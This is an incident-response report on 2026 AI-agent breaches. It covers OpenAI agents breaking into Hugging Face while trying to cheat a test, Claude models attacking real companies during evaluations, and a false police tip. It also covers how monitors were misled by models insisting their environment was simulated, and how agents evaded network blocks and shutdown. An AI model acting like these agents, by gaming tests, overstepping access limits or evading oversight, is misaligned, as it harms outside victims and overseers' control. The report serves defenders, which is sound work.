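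The agents had obtained one of the signing keys that Hugging Face's systems use to issue identity tokens, which work like short-lived passes. The key let them make valid tokens of their own, so revoking every stolen token would not have stopped them unless someone also replaced the key. A playbook that tells staff to revoke stolen credentials can easily miss this, because tokens made later won't be on the list staff draw up.

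OpenAI unintentionally provided an outside check on this work. Its staff asked Hugging Face to revoke the stolen credentials and learned that it had already done so (Willison, 2026, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*).

Responders also rebuilt about a third of the infrastructure from clean copies, according to Rob T. Lee, a former head of research at SANS. The agents had left test code on the machines that looked just like rootkits, programs that hide an intruder's access. Telling real rootkits from harmless test code would have taken time, and a mistake could have left an intruder inside. Rebuilding avoids this work, provided that the team can rebuild quickly and has saved the evidence first.

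The damage was small for such deep access. Schneier quotes the company's finding that the agents reached some records of search queries and five customer datasets, all apparently related to the test they were trying to cheat on. They had also gained permission to change internal source code, but a review found no unauthorised changes, and the published software matched its expected digital fingerprints. Dubach cautions in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that some data may still have left even if the reviewed logs show no bulk copying.

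### More evidence than people can read

At one minute per action, an analyst would need 293 hours, or more than seven working weeks, to review all 17,600 actions. Most of the actions failed, but an analyst would have to identify the failures before skipping them. Hugging Face had AI agents read the log instead, and says they did in hours what would usually take days.

Hugging Face's reconstruction describes a single agent, but METR and Redwood's investigators later estimated that about 700 had joined the attack. Many were expendable. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) reports that agents recruited others that were near the end of their runs, or had already seen forbidden answers, for experiments likely to end badly for them. A human intruder who has spent weeks getting in usually avoids anything that might reveal the intrusion, so responders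 who see a burst of clumsy, failed attempts in the log may conclude that the attacker is incompetent, when other agents are learning from each failure.

Blocking such an attacker one route at a time also makes little sense. When Hugging Face's defences blocked one connection, the agents tried another, and they rebuilt their tools whenever a temporary machine disappeared. Cutting network access for the whole affected area worked better because it left the agents no other route.

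Lee adds that the log contained the agents' musings and details they had made up. A note about a stolen password might refer to a password that never existed, whereas investigators normally assume that an intruder's notes describe something real, if only a plan. Responders have to check these claims against records from their own systems, which gives them more to read.

Defenders may be able to exploit the agents' haste. SANS recommends planting decoy credentials with no legitimate use, so that any attempt to use one sets off an alarm. A careful person might leave them alone, but an agent that tries everything probably won't. Hugging Face's team said it should have had such decoys. They would also have helped with the severity problem, because one use of a decoy is enough to justify a call. Nobody has yet shown how well decoys work against agents that expect them.

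### The refusal

Hugging Face's responders first sent the evidence to leading commercial models, which run on their suppliers' servers. This meant submitting large amounts of real attack code, which the suppliers' safety filters blocked. Hugging Face does not name the models, but ZenML and noze, in their summaries of the later timeline, name Anthropic's Claude Opus and Fable.

The filters exist to stop criminals from using the models to build attacks. The Cloud Security Alliance (2026), an industry body, explains that a filter trained to spot malicious material can't distinguish a responder studying an attack from someone preparing one. Both may paste in the same code and ask what it does. If the filter accepted the explanation "I am responding to an incident", attackers would soon start using it. Hugging Face says that its experience is not an argument against safety measures on these models.

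A supplier can solve this only by finding out who its users are, which takes too long during an incident. Where a supplier offers verified defenders wider access, the team has to apply in advance and check that the approval covers the accounts its responders will use. Gadi Evron, who led the Cloud Security Alliance's review of the Hugging Face incident, advises organisations to arrange access to both commercial and open-weight models that can do security work.

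The responders switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and ran it on Hugging Face's own servers so that the analysis sent no stolen credentials or attack data outside the company. The model helped them decode data that the agents had disguised, and they found about four times as many exposed secrets as a simple search of the logs had. A team that replaced only the credentials found by the simple search would have missed about three-quarters of them. Hugging Face avoided that mistake by replacing credentials more widely, but few organisations could replace all of theirs at short notice.

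This kind of failure can develop without any mistake by the response team. Suppose the team tests a hosted model on attack logs in March, and it works. In May, the supplier tightens its filter after criminals misuse the model. In June, the team's procedure, software and staff are the same, but the model refuses to analyze the logs. The team's own records would show no change, so anyone reviewing them would find nothing to correct.

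It is unclear whether this happened to Hugging Face. The company writes that it did not anticipate the refusals, but that may be because the models had accepted such material before or because nobody had ever tried. The evidence that newer models refuse more is thin. The blog rentierdigital reports that Krell, a security researcher at Suzu Labs, keeps using an older model, Claude Opus 4.6, because later ones restrict his work more. Even if his experience is typical, staying with an old hosted model helps only until the supplier withdraws it.

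### Can responders trust the fallback?

A downloaded model changes only if its owner changes it, so a supplier's new policy can't disable it overnight. But it can have hidden behaviour, and Hugging Face's team acknowledged that it had not checked GLM-5.2 for this before relying on it, according to SANS. Someone could train a model to work normally but omit certain findings when particular text appears in a log. There is no sign that GLM-5.2 did this. Running it in-house kept the evidence private but could not ensure that its answers were complete.

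Ordinary mistakes are probably a greater danger than sabotage. A model can misread disguised code or invent a step to complete a timeline. The log that the model read in this incident already contained fabrications. Attackers can also write instructions into the log, hoping the model will follow them. A fallback model should therefore have no internet access and no permission to change anything.

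Teams can also limit the harm from the model's mistakes by letting it add systems and credentials to the list for replacement, but requiring a person with independent evidence to remove anything. This is safer because wrongly marking a server as compromised leads to an unnecessary rebuild, while wrongly marking it as clean may let an attacker keep access.

Smaller organisations may not be able to run a model of this size. SANS advises them to rent the capacity from a provider, use software that works with any model and get the arrangement approved in advance. This is cheaper, but it again sends the evidence outside the organisation and relies on a supplier who can change the terms. If the model is open-weight, the team can at least move it to another provider.

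### From nine questions to three tests

SANS drew up nine readiness questions from a debriefing that Hugging Face's team gave to security leaders:

| Subject | Question, in shortened form |
|---|---|
| Detection | If a slow attack began at 2 a.m. on a Saturday, would someone get a page within an hour? |
| Investigation | How soon could the team produce a reliable timeline from more evidence than it usually reviews in a quarter? |
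| Identity | What has a randomly chosen service account done in the past 90 days, and what can it reach? |
| Credentials | How long would it take to replace every credential, and when did the team last really do it? |
| Model access | If a supplier's model refused the evidence, could the team switch without a purchasing process? |
| Agent privilege | What limits apply to the organisation's own agents, and do they work? |
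| Software integrity | Could the organisation prove that nobody had altered its software? |
| Supplier incident | Does the plan cover a break-in caused by a supplier's internal test? |
| Exercises | Has the team practised handling two or more serious incidents in one week? |

SANS sells courses on these subjects, and calls the list a self-check rather than an audit. The questions are still useful because a team can measure the answers to most of them. If the team doesn't, staff will answer from memory and may be wrong. In June, Hugging Face's staff might well have said that a weekend alert would reach someone.

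A team could test model access each quarter by running real attack logs through every model in its plan. It would remove live credentials, choose perhaps 100 records it already understands, and use the accounts it would use in an incident. For each model it would count the refusals and the correct answers. If a hosted model refused 4 records in March and 61 in June, the team would know to start with a different model. The team should test the fallback model the same way from a cold start, since loading it also takes time. If a model began refusing records the day after a quarterly test, the team might not notice for three months, so it would help to send a few records automatically every week. The team should warn the supplier first, because repeated submissions of attack code can look like misuse.

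The detection question calls for a test at an inconvenient hour, such as early on a Saturday. Someone creates harmless events on several systems, each minor alone but together looking like a spreading intruder. The person on duty does not know when the test will happen. The team measures the time from the first event until that person responds, and fails if it exceeds an hour. Hugging Face says it has since improved its alerting so that severe signals page a responder within minutes on any day, and this test would check whether minor signals ever get rated as severe. The team should also count false alarms.

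For credentials, the team could pick one working system each quarter, replace everything that grants access to it, including the signing keys, and time the work. It would then try all the old credentials, which should fail while the service keeps running. This test would miss any credential that was not in the inventory, so the team should also watch the system's logins for a week and trace any that use a credential it did not issue in the replacement. The first attempt will probably break something, so the team should make it on a weekday morning, when the engineers who can repair the system are at work.

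## Tests run with outside partners: breaches that came to light months later

Two days after OpenAI first spoke publicly about the Hugging Face incident, Anthropic began searching the records of its own security tests for similar cases and found three within a day. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, reports that Claude models had broken into the real systems of three organisations in tests going back to April.

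No responder stopped any of these attacks, because nobody knew about them. The two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach hadn't noticed them either. Each run involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work, so a person watching live would have had time to intervene.

### A test that both companies thought was offline

The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a machine in an invented setting and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Irregular, a company that tests models for several AI developers, built them. Anthropic told the model in the prompt that it was in a simulation without internet access, but the machines did have access. Anthropic attributes this to a misunderstanding between the two companies. The prompt also didn't limit where the model could look.

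In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose web domain matched the name of the invented target, and obtained several hundred rows from a live database. Claude Mythos 5 published a harmful package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software. Fifteen real systems ran the package in the hour or so before PyPI's security systems removed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to get into a security company. An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, but stopped after concluding that the company was real.

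Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* attributes the match between the invented company's name and a real domain to human error. Irregular's engineers normally check that an invented company doesn't exist, but they missed this domain because it was little known. Models belonging to several of Irregular's customers targeted it. Because people register new domains all the time, Irregular now wants to repeat the check before each run.

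Anthropic wrote the prompt and Irregular built the environment, so neither had a reason to compare the two. Irregular's staff could have seen an open connection without suspecting a mistake, since some of Irregular's tests need internet access to be realistic. Anthropic's staff could have read "no internet access" in the prompt and assumed somebody had checked.

Irregular plans to keep a better record of what the companies agree, which would help, but testing the connection before each run would help more. A program inside the environment could try to contact a server that the developer controls, and if the message arrived, the run would not start. This takes minutes and doesn't depend on anyone remembering a meeting. The test would not detect a connection that opened later, so somebody would still have to watch the network during the run.

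### Why monitoring missed the breaches

Anthropic monitored some high-risk evaluations live. For the rest, it generally ran automated reviews afterwards on a sample of transcripts (records of what a model read, wrote and did), according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

Sampling often misses rare events. The three incidents involved 6 of the 141,006 runs that Anthropic searched, or about 1 in 23,500. If reviewers had picked one run in ten at random, they would have had a 47 per cent chance of picking at least one of the six. With one run in a hundred, the chance falls to 6 per cent. Anthropic doesn't give the size of its sample.

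Even a reviewer who opened the right transcript would have had to tell a real attack from a simulated one. Irregular found that existing monitoring tools flag most of the actions a model is supposed to take, while the real incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps. In a follow-up on 9 September, Anthropic (2026) reported running the filters from its public products on the three cases. The filters triggered almost at once, probably because the instructions described an attack exercise, and filters like that would also stop every legitimate test.

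Monitoring for these tests has to track where the traffic went, which network records can show regardless of what the model wrote about its situation. AISI was able to stop its July tests because it noticed unusual data transfers. Casar (2026), a member of the US House of Representatives, asked Anthropic whether anyone had collected network logs from these environments and who was responsible for reading them. He wrote on 2 September that the company's reply had not addressed the question. If the logs existed but nobody read them, someone needs to be assigned to read them, but if they did not exist, the companies first need new equipment or software to collect them.

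### Google, Meta and a false police tip

Other companies had similar cases. An executive of the security firm Mitiga writes in TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* that a Gemini model breached three companies in May and that Google took roughly four months to confirm it. Outsiders can't tell whether Google was slow to detect the breach or slow to disclose it, because they don't know when Google found it. A Meta model also hacked a real company during a safety test, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*, which describes the pattern as a problem in the supply chain for evaluations.

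If several developers use the same supplier, one faulty scenario can cause incidents at all of them, so the first to find it should call the supplier at once. Anthropic had identified its three cases by Friday 24 July and told Irregular the following Monday. Anthropic had already stopped its own cyber evaluations, but it could not stop those of Irregular's other customers.

The false police tip came from a test that Anthropic ran itself, in which the model was meant to be online. On 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 was carrying out example tasks on randomly selected web pages when it reached a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. It filled in a form there, claiming to have seen someone who matched a description, but the site's spam filter caught the tip before any investigator saw it. The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* quotes Anthropic's explanation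 that the instructions forbade logging in, buying things and submitting "anything destructive", but didn't rule out submitting forms. A monitor that checks only for broken rules might well have missed this.

Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip* (2026) reports that Anthropic found the false tip after 72 days and told the police nine days later, a delay the police called unacceptable. In July, Anthropic had taken three days to notify three companies about much more serious events. The police could not judge how much the tip mattered until Anthropic told them, though Anthropic may have thought it too minor to be urgent.

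| Event | Happened (2026) | Found | Affected parties told | Made public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, fourth breach | January | August | By 9 September | 9 September |
| Anthropic, first three breaches disclosed | From April | 24 July | 27 July (two of three reached) | 30 July |
| Google, three companies breached | May | | | September |
| Meta, one company hacked | | | | August |
| Anthropic, false police tip | 18 July | 28 September | 7 October | 9 October |

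### How a look-back review works

The fourth breach is in the table because Anthropic's first look-back review missed it. The review went wrong at the first step, choosing which old logs to search. To disclose quickly, Anthropic had used an AI agent to search for evidence instead of checking every transcript, and the search missed a set of transcripts from runs with internet access. Staff came across them in August while gathering material for METR. They included a January break-in by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6.

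Nobody had read those transcripts, so more careful reading would not have helped, but a count from an independent source might have. If a computing cluster's records list 150,000 test runs and the reviewers have only 141,000 transcripts, the reviewers know before they start that some are missing.

Anthropic then searched a much larger set of roughly 481 million transcripts, including ones from training and from tests unrelated to security. A simple scan for signs of internet access, such as public network addresses, picked out 9.2 million transcripts, just under 2 per cent, which Claude then read. Anthropic reports that this search found the four known incidents again and no others as severe.

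No team of people could read 9.2 million transcripts, so the quality of such a review depends on the model that reads them. A newer model may notice what an older one missed, which is a reason to repeat a search when a better model becomes available. But the text in a transcript can mislead newer models too. Anthropic tested one of its monitors, built on Claude Opus 4.8, on the Mythos 5 case. The monitor flagged only about 1 per cent of the actions, because Mythos 5 had kept writing that its surroundings were simulated. When staff removed that reasoning and left only the actions and their results, the monitor flagged about half.

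But removing the reasoning from every transcript would be a mistake. In the research model's case, the monitor detected the harm only because the model had written about it in its reasoning. It makes sense to read each suspicious transcript once with the reasoning and once without, and to send it to a person if either reading raises a concern. This roughly doubles the reading and adds false alarms. If a reader wrongly flagged one transcript in a thousand, staff would have 9,200 false alarms to check from 9.2 million transcripts, so the reader also has to rank the transcripts it flags.

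The search found all four known incidents again, which is encouraging but only weak evidence about how many others remain. A search that catches only two-thirds of such incidents would still find all four about one time in five, and the people who designed this one also knew what they were looking for.

Reading a random sample of the discarded transcripts can't rule out missed incidents either. If staff read 10,000 of the roughly 472 million transcripts that the first scan discarded and find nothing, they can conclude, at the usual 95 per cent confidence, only that fewer than about 3 in 10,000 contain an incident. At that rate, up to about 140,000 of the discarded transcripts could still contain one.

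Planting test cases gives a more useful estimate of how many incidents a review misses. Someone outside the review team writes 50 realistic incidents of various kinds and hides them among the logs. If the reviewers find 45, their search catches about 90 per cent of incidents like these. If they also find nine real ones, there are probably about ten in all, including one they missed. The estimate doesn't cover kinds of incident that nobody thought to plant.

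The police tip was probably a case of that kind. Anthropic found it 19 days after publishing the results of the wide search. The transcript may not have been among the 481 million, or a reader looking for break-ins may have passed over a web form as harmless. Anthropic has since extended its review to tests that allow the model online. The Tribune's *Anthropic restricts internet access in internal AI evaluations after Claude bypasses safeguards* describes some of the results, including a model that ran commands on a university's server after a scientific tool there returned an error. Anthropic considers these cases much less severe than the four breaches. The company has also cut back live internet access across its internal evaluations until it can show that its safeguards are reliable.

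Anthropic still had its January transcripts in August, but the victims may no longer have had all their logs from the time of the breaches. The Mitiga executive gives 90 days as a typical period for keeping logs. Anyone breached in April who heard on 27 July learned of it 88 to 117 days afterwards, and the victim of the January breach learned of it more than six months afterwards. A company that no longer has its logs may have to rely on the developer's transcript to learn what happened on its own servers.

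Developers should therefore keep logs for longer than their slowest detection has taken, and send the relevant evidence with the notice. Irregular suggests agreeing in advance how companies will share transcripts, which can contain other people's stolen data. Developers also have to suspend automatic deletion on the day a review begins, or the oldest logs will be deleted while staff are still deciding where to look. A published review should state the period it covers. Casar complained that Anthropic had not fully explained which months, models and kinds of test its 141,006 runs included, so an outsider could not tell whether earlier tests had no breaches or had not been searched.

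### New conditions for partners

Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations on 23 July. According to its 31 August post, it resumed internal evaluations after a brief pause and external ones after drawing up a set of practices for its partners. It also paused its riskier reinforcement-learning environments for several weeks. Most had restarted by the end of August, but some still needed a manual check or better monitoring.

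The practices apply to partners who test unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards. Environments should have no internet access by default, and partners should verify this before every evaluation. They should also have the model try to escape under close human supervision. They should make sure each task can be solved, because a model with an impossible task tends to look for a solution elsewhere. Prompts should give instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", rather than claims about the environment that may be false. If a run leaves its permitted scope, a monitor should end it and alert a person.

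These measures fit the failure well, and Anthropic reports that its own new blocking monitors reliably catch such behaviour. But Anthropic, like OpenAI, built its monitors after the incidents, so catching this behaviour is a fairly easy test. The practices also don't set how long partners must keep logs or include a shutdown rehearsal by the two companies together. If a partner's monitor raises an alert at night, the partner's staff need to know whom to call at the developer and whether they may stop the whole evaluation without permission.

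Time pressure will make the checks hard to keep up. Irregular usually has 48 to 72 hours to complete an evaluation involving thousands of simulations. A day of escape testing would take a third to a half of that time. Unless the developer adds the day to the schedule, partners will be tempted to shorten the checks once a few evaluations have gone well.

Anthropic also changed its view of the cause. In July it described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a model failure, but by September it had concluded that it had relied too heavily on what the models wrote about their own beliefs. When staff edited the Mythos 5 transcript to make it clearer that the internet was real, the model still went ahead with harmful actions and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. In simulated repeats of the exercise, Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82 per cent of runs,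 compared with 31 per cent for Claude Opus 5 and 33 per cent for Claude Mythos 5.1. The newer models did better, but a partner testing them still can't rely on an instruction to stay offline in place of a closed network.

### The 150 engineers

According to Anthropic's post, the company began an effort to strengthen its security in early April, before it knew of any breach, because it thought its exposure was growing faster than its defences. It moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, had some researchers switch to safeguards and security, and paused work on most new product features. Each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its old work, and most had done so by early summer. ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* instead presents the transfer of the 150 engineers as one of the changes Anthropic announced after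 the incidents.

This surge was meant to be temporary, and it was largely over when Anthropic discovered the breaches. At least one breach happened after the surge began, since Casar dates the research model's attack to June. Anthropic acknowledges that the effort overlooked evaluations, especially those run by third parties. Nobody had assigned that risk to the extra staff, so they couldn't help with it.

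Some of the protections built during the surge will outlast it. Anthropic's computing clusters now block outgoing traffic by default, and fewer accounts have standing access to sensitive systems. Maintaining these protections doesn't take 150 people, but they will gradually weaken unless someone reviews the exceptions that teams request.

The ability to respond is easier to lose, because the engineers who best understand a cluster may go back to product work. Before one of them leaves, the permanent team should isolate the cluster once without her help. If they can't, her work isn't finished, even if she has completed every item on her list. Anthropic doesn't say whether its criteria included such a test. The engineers who went back could also serve as a reserve for large incidents if they keep their access and practise.

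Product engineers who join such a team can already read code and logs. They mostly lack experience in judging whether an alert about an AI agent is real, and Anthropic has evidence that this is difficult. In its separate checks on training environments, human reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false positives, so flawed environments stayed in use too long.

A new engineer's training could start with 20 transcripts from old security tests, three of which show the model leaving the test network. In one, the model's output includes a persuasive argument that everything is simulated. The engineer decides which runs they would have stopped, and an instructor reviews the mistakes the same day, including needless stops as well as missed escapes. Next, while an experienced responder watches, the engineer stops a harmless run at a partner's site, saves its logs, revokes its credentials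 and calls the partner's contact. An engineer who had only read the playbook might discover during this exercise that the partner's contact number was out of date.

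## Tabletop exercises run by CISA, RAND and the AI companies

An organisation can also use a tabletop exercise to find an outdated contact number without stopping a real run. A facilitator adds to the scenario in stages, for example with a second alert or a call from a journalist, and asks the participants each time what they would do. Exercise designers call these additions injects. Nobody touches a working system, so a team can rehearse an event that would be too dangerous to stage.

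The design of a tabletop exercise starts with an objective. According to the journalist Hurley, in *How to get your tabletop exercise started*, Howard Foard, who runs exercises at the consulting firm Booz Allen, first asks clients why they want one. If a company wants to know whether its night staff would stop a run without asking permission, it needs a scenario set at night, a run that somebody wants to keep going, and a participant from the real on-call rota. The questions should force a decision ("Do you pause it now?" rather than "What are the considerations?"). Before the exercise, the organisers should write down the outcome they hope for, or they will be tempted to treat whatever happens as a success. A notetaker records what people decide and when, for the after-action report.

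### CISA's two exercises in 2024

On 13 June 2024, CISA held the US government's first tabletop exercise with companies on AI security incidents, at a Microsoft office in Reston, Virginia. CISA's Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC), through which the agency plans with private companies, organised it. CISA reports that the exercise lasted four hours and brought together more than 50 experts. Participants included Amazon Web Services, Microsoft, NVIDIA, OpenAI, Palantir, the FBI and the National Security Agency (NSA). CyberScoop (2024) reports that cybersecurity agencies from Australia, Britain, Canada and New Zealand observed.

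The participants worked through a cyberattack involving an AI system. CISA did not disclose the details at the time, which Axios' *Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia join feds for first AI attack simulation* (2024) describes as normal for such exercises, but it has since put scenario material on its website. According to CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series*, the agency wanted to explore how companies and government could share information, examine how companies respond to an AI incident with several stages, find weaknesses in both sides' plans, and assess what each side needed from the other.

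Nobody could fail any of these objectives. They suited CISA's exercise, which was meant to gather material for a document, but a company that copied them would learn little about whether its staff can contain an incident. Foard prefers objectives that a team can measure.

The clearest result CISA reported was modest. Clayton Romans of the JCDC told Axios that the exercise helped the agency learn whom to contact at companies after an AI incident, and helped companies learn whom to contact in government. This knowledge is useful but goes out of date as people change jobs. OpenAI took part in June 2024, and two years later its agents broke into Hugging Face. CISA listed the organisations that took part but not the people, so its list can't be used to check whether anyone who attended was still in a position to use what they had learned.

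Scale AI, a company that supplies data for training AI models, hosted the second exercise later in 2024. This time CISA tested a draft playbook with AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure who were adding AI to their systems. About 150 specialists took part in the two exercises, so the second was probably larger. Testing a draft on the people who will have to use it is a good method, and few organisations would find it expensive to copy. CISA says the exercises helped refine the playbook, but its announcement gives no example of a passage they changed.

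### A playbook for AI systems under attack

CISA had promised the playbook by the end of 2024 and published it in January 2025 as the *JCDC AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook*. It explains how companies can voluntarily share information about incidents and vulnerabilities in AI systems, and what CISA may do with that information. CISA promised to update it regularly.

The exercises behind the playbook treated the AI system mainly as a target. Palo Alto Networks, one of the participants, described the first as simulating "the compromise of a critical AI system". This was reasonable in June 2024, when few companies ran agents that could attack anyone. By the summer of 2026, agents from several AI companies had attacked outsiders, and a playbook about protecting AI systems covered only what the victims should do, not what the companies running the agents should do.

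Sharing information early still made sense for Hugging Face in July 2026, because it had an intruder and technical details that other companies could search for. If it had shared these with partners on 13 July, OpenAI might have looked for the same traffic in its own records several days before it did. OpenAI's difficulty came earlier, on 27 June, when its responders knew of no intruder, stolen data or outside victim. A procedure for reporting cyberattacks would have been little help to them because they didn't think they were dealing with one.

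CISA, NIST and the NSA covered control incidents in a separate document in October 2026. The document defines these as incidents in which the AI system is the source, according to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*. An incident in which an agent follows instructions planted by an attacker does not count, because somebody instructed the agent.

The distinction makes sense for investigators, but the person on call often can't tell in time which kind of incident it is. The first page of the playbook should therefore cover both kinds, and exercises should start before participants know which kind they are facing.

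TechTarget's *It's time to update incident response for the AI era* reports that Craig Porter, an analyst at Gartner, keeps finding organisations without a shared definition of an AI incident. A tabletop exercise can reveal this in its first ten minutes. The facilitator describes an agent that has exceeded its limits without doing any damage, and asks everyone to write down whether this is an incident and who should handle it. If the security team and the research team write different answers, an alert about a real case would probably have reached nobody.

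### RAND's Robot Insurgency

RAND, an American policy research organisation, has published more about its exercises than CISA has. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of a scenario called Robot Insurgency, held over two months starting in spring 2025. Each run lasted two hours and required no preparation, so that RAND could repeat the exercise with different people. In each run, 11 to 14 participants played the senior US officials who advise the president in a national security crisis, and a facilitator played the National Security Advisor.

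In the first turn, a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems has killed 26 people in Los Angeles. Nobody knows who is responsible. An expert briefs the participants, who ask questions and recommend a response. One week later in the scenario, they learn that uncontrolled AI agents carried out the attack, have spread through networks worldwide and are taking over factories. They decide again and review their earlier advice.

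The participants' advice depended heavily on who they thought was behind the attack. They wanted to prepare for a military confrontation if it was China, but to get China's help in locking down networks quickly if it was a rogue AI agent, and they could hardly do both. They called measures that made sense in either case "no-regret" options. These included strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and isolating data centres that the attacker might have compromised.

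An AI company can apply this idea by listing no-regret and low-regret steps before an incident and estimating the downside of each, so that the person on call can act before identifying the culprit. For OpenAI on 19 July, pausing every high-risk run connected to the affected service would have been a no-regret step, or at least a low-regret one.

RAND's scenario skips a week between its two turns. That gap turned out to be realistic, since about a week passed in July 2026 between Hugging Face detecting the intrusion and OpenAI discovering that its own agents were responsible. But responders would have had their best chance to contain the agents during the skipped week. By the second turn the agents are everywhere, and many participants thought an effective response might be nearly impossible. The exercise therefore shows more about what a government would need after containment has failed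 than about how to contain the agents.

In all four runs, participants wanted to shut down the machines at risk but doubted that the government could do it. They didn't know which machines were in use and where, how to reach the companies that owned them, or what else would fail in a shutdown. OpenAI had a small version of this problem in July, when it declared a shutdown complete and then found another copy of the model running. In one run, participants pointed out that the agents would probably have compromised the telephone and data networks needed to coordinate the response. A company has the same problem if its responders discuss the shutdown in a chat system its agents can read.

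RAND's findings list what participants thought they lacked, which is useful for planning but can't show that any of the suggested capabilities would work. About two-thirds of the 50 participants were analysts from RAND and other research organisations rather than current or former officials, and one run included only one person with government experience. RAND staff decided from written notes which issues had mattered most. They recorded what people discussed but not how long decisions took. RAND plans further runs in which participants criticise playbooks written in advance, which should give better evidence of whether a plan is usable.

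### Three cabinets and a popular model

RAND Europe later ran a related exercise with the UK's AISI and Mila, an AI research institute in Quebec. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes one session each in Germany, the Netherlands and France. In each, 15 to 20 senior officials played cabinet ministers.

The scenario concerned FlowGPT, a fictional AI model that the government had publicly funded and that criminals were using for large-scale cyberattacks. In the first turn, ministers could put pressure on its developer, although this meant admitting that they had backed a dangerous product. In the second turn, a competitor released an equally capable open-weight model with few safeguards, which removed that option.

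The change between the turns is well designed because it removes the ability to order a shutdown, on which most containment plans depend. Someone can give that order while a developer runs the model on its own servers. Once thousands of people have copies, that is no longer possible, and the response has to shift to protecting likely victims. A company that releases open-weight models could likewise ask its staff what they would still be able to do the day after release.

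The officials had no agreed threshold for when a series of AI-enabled attacks becomes a national crisis, so they spent time debating what they were facing instead of responding to it. They also depended on the developer's account of how dangerous its own model was. A year earlier, *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) had found no clear threshold for when losing control of an AI system should trigger an emergency response, and had urged developers to write escalation procedures and practise them regularly. In August 2026, thirteen months after that paper, OpenAI was still developing its severity-based triggers.

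A threshold helps only if a tired person can apply it. "Call the commander if there is a significant loss of control" would have started the same debate that the officials had. "Call the commander if an agent reaches any outside address not on the run's list" would leave much less to argue about, but would cause some unnecessary calls. An exercise can compare the two wordings by giving each to a different group with the same alert.

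The European sessions were about criminals misusing a model, so they provide little evidence about agents that misbehave on their own. They also tested ministers rather than the people who would have to switch anything off. But officials in three countries all lacked a threshold, so the problem is less likely to be one group's poor preparation.

### What the AI companies rehearse

Axios reported in October 2026 that leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies were privately working through what would happen after a catastrophic AI incident. Several people in the industry expected one within six to twelve months, most likely a cyberattack that disrupted banking, internet access, power or water. In NDTV's *AI Companies Prepare For Public Backlash After Potential Catastrophic Incident*, an OpenAI spokesperson says the company "conducts preparedness exercises" in which teams work through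 a range of scenarios, but does not regard the scenarios as inevitable.

OpenAI confirmed in its statement that it holds exercises, but did not say how often, what the results were, or whether they involve the people who would have to stop an agent. Digital Trends' *AI companies expect a catastrophic AI incident* reports that Anthropic declined to comment, and describes much of the planning as preparation for briefing Congress before angry lawmakers write new rules. This planning is worthwhile, but it covers what happens after containment has failed and does not give executives practice at approving a shutdown in the middle of the night.

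The companies may well run more practical exercises that they don't discuss. They have reason to keep the details private, since an attacker could learn from a full after-action report which alerts go unread and which staff are hard to reach on weekends. They could still publish the date of each exercise, the number of limits that participants missed, and the share of corrections finished on time. This information wouldn't help an attacker much, and outsiders could use it to see whether a company was still working on last year's corrections.

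### A two-hour exercise for an AI company

The following invented exercise tests whether an on-call engineer would stop an expensive training run on ambiguous evidence. Eight people take part: the engineer, a security responder, the researcher who leads the run, an engineer from the computing cluster's operations team, a lawyer, the incident commander, a facilitator and a notetaker with a clock. The facilitator has privately told the commander not to answer the phone. Consultants often use this complication. Hurley quotes one who tells her clients that the chief information officer is stuck in an elevator.

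The participants sit in separate rooms and communicate as they would at night. FDD (2026), a Washington think tank, describes a NATO exercise in which participants in Poland and in their home countries had difficulty coordinating across time zones. Seating everyone around one table would have removed that difficulty. It would also remove the engineer's difficulty in this exercise, because the commander would be sitting opposite.

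The run costs 20,000 dollars an hour, and the system last saved a copy of the model three hours ago. The engineer knows that stopping the run for two hours would cost 100,000 dollars, with 60,000 for repeating the lost work and 40,000 for idle machines. The participants get ten minutes of instructions, the scenario runs for 65 minutes in real time, and the remaining 45 minutes are for review.

| Scenario time | What participants learn | Time limit and failure |
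|---|---|---|
| 02:10 | A medium-severity alert reports that one agent has sent data to an unknown outside address. The run's description allows agents to "look up documents" but does not say where. | 15 minutes to pause the run or record evidence that the agent stayed within its limits. Deciding to keep watching is a failure. |
| At the first call to the commander | Nobody answers. | 5 minutes to reach a deputy who may decide, or to act without one. |
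| 02:30 | Twelve more agents have sent data to the same address. | 5 minutes to order the whole run stopped. |
| At the order to stop | The stop mechanism reports success. A network log, which the facilitator hands over only if somebody asks for it, shows three agents still sending data. | 10 minutes to ask for the log and name someone who can cut off the three agents. |
| 02:55 | An outside company asks why its server is receiving login attempts from the AI company's network. | 10 minutes to decide who will answer and which records to preserve. |
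| 03:05 | The researcher wants to restart at 06:00 to meet a deadline. | 10 minutes to name who may approve this and what evidence they need. Approval without a search of earlier logs is a failure. |

The scenario includes an outside company because about half of the incidents AI companies disclosed between July and October 2026 reached an outside party, according to a Mitiga executive writing in TechRadar. If the engineer pauses the run before 02:30, the facilitator changes the second alert so that the twelve agents belong to another run on the same cluster, and the team has to decide how far to extend the stop.

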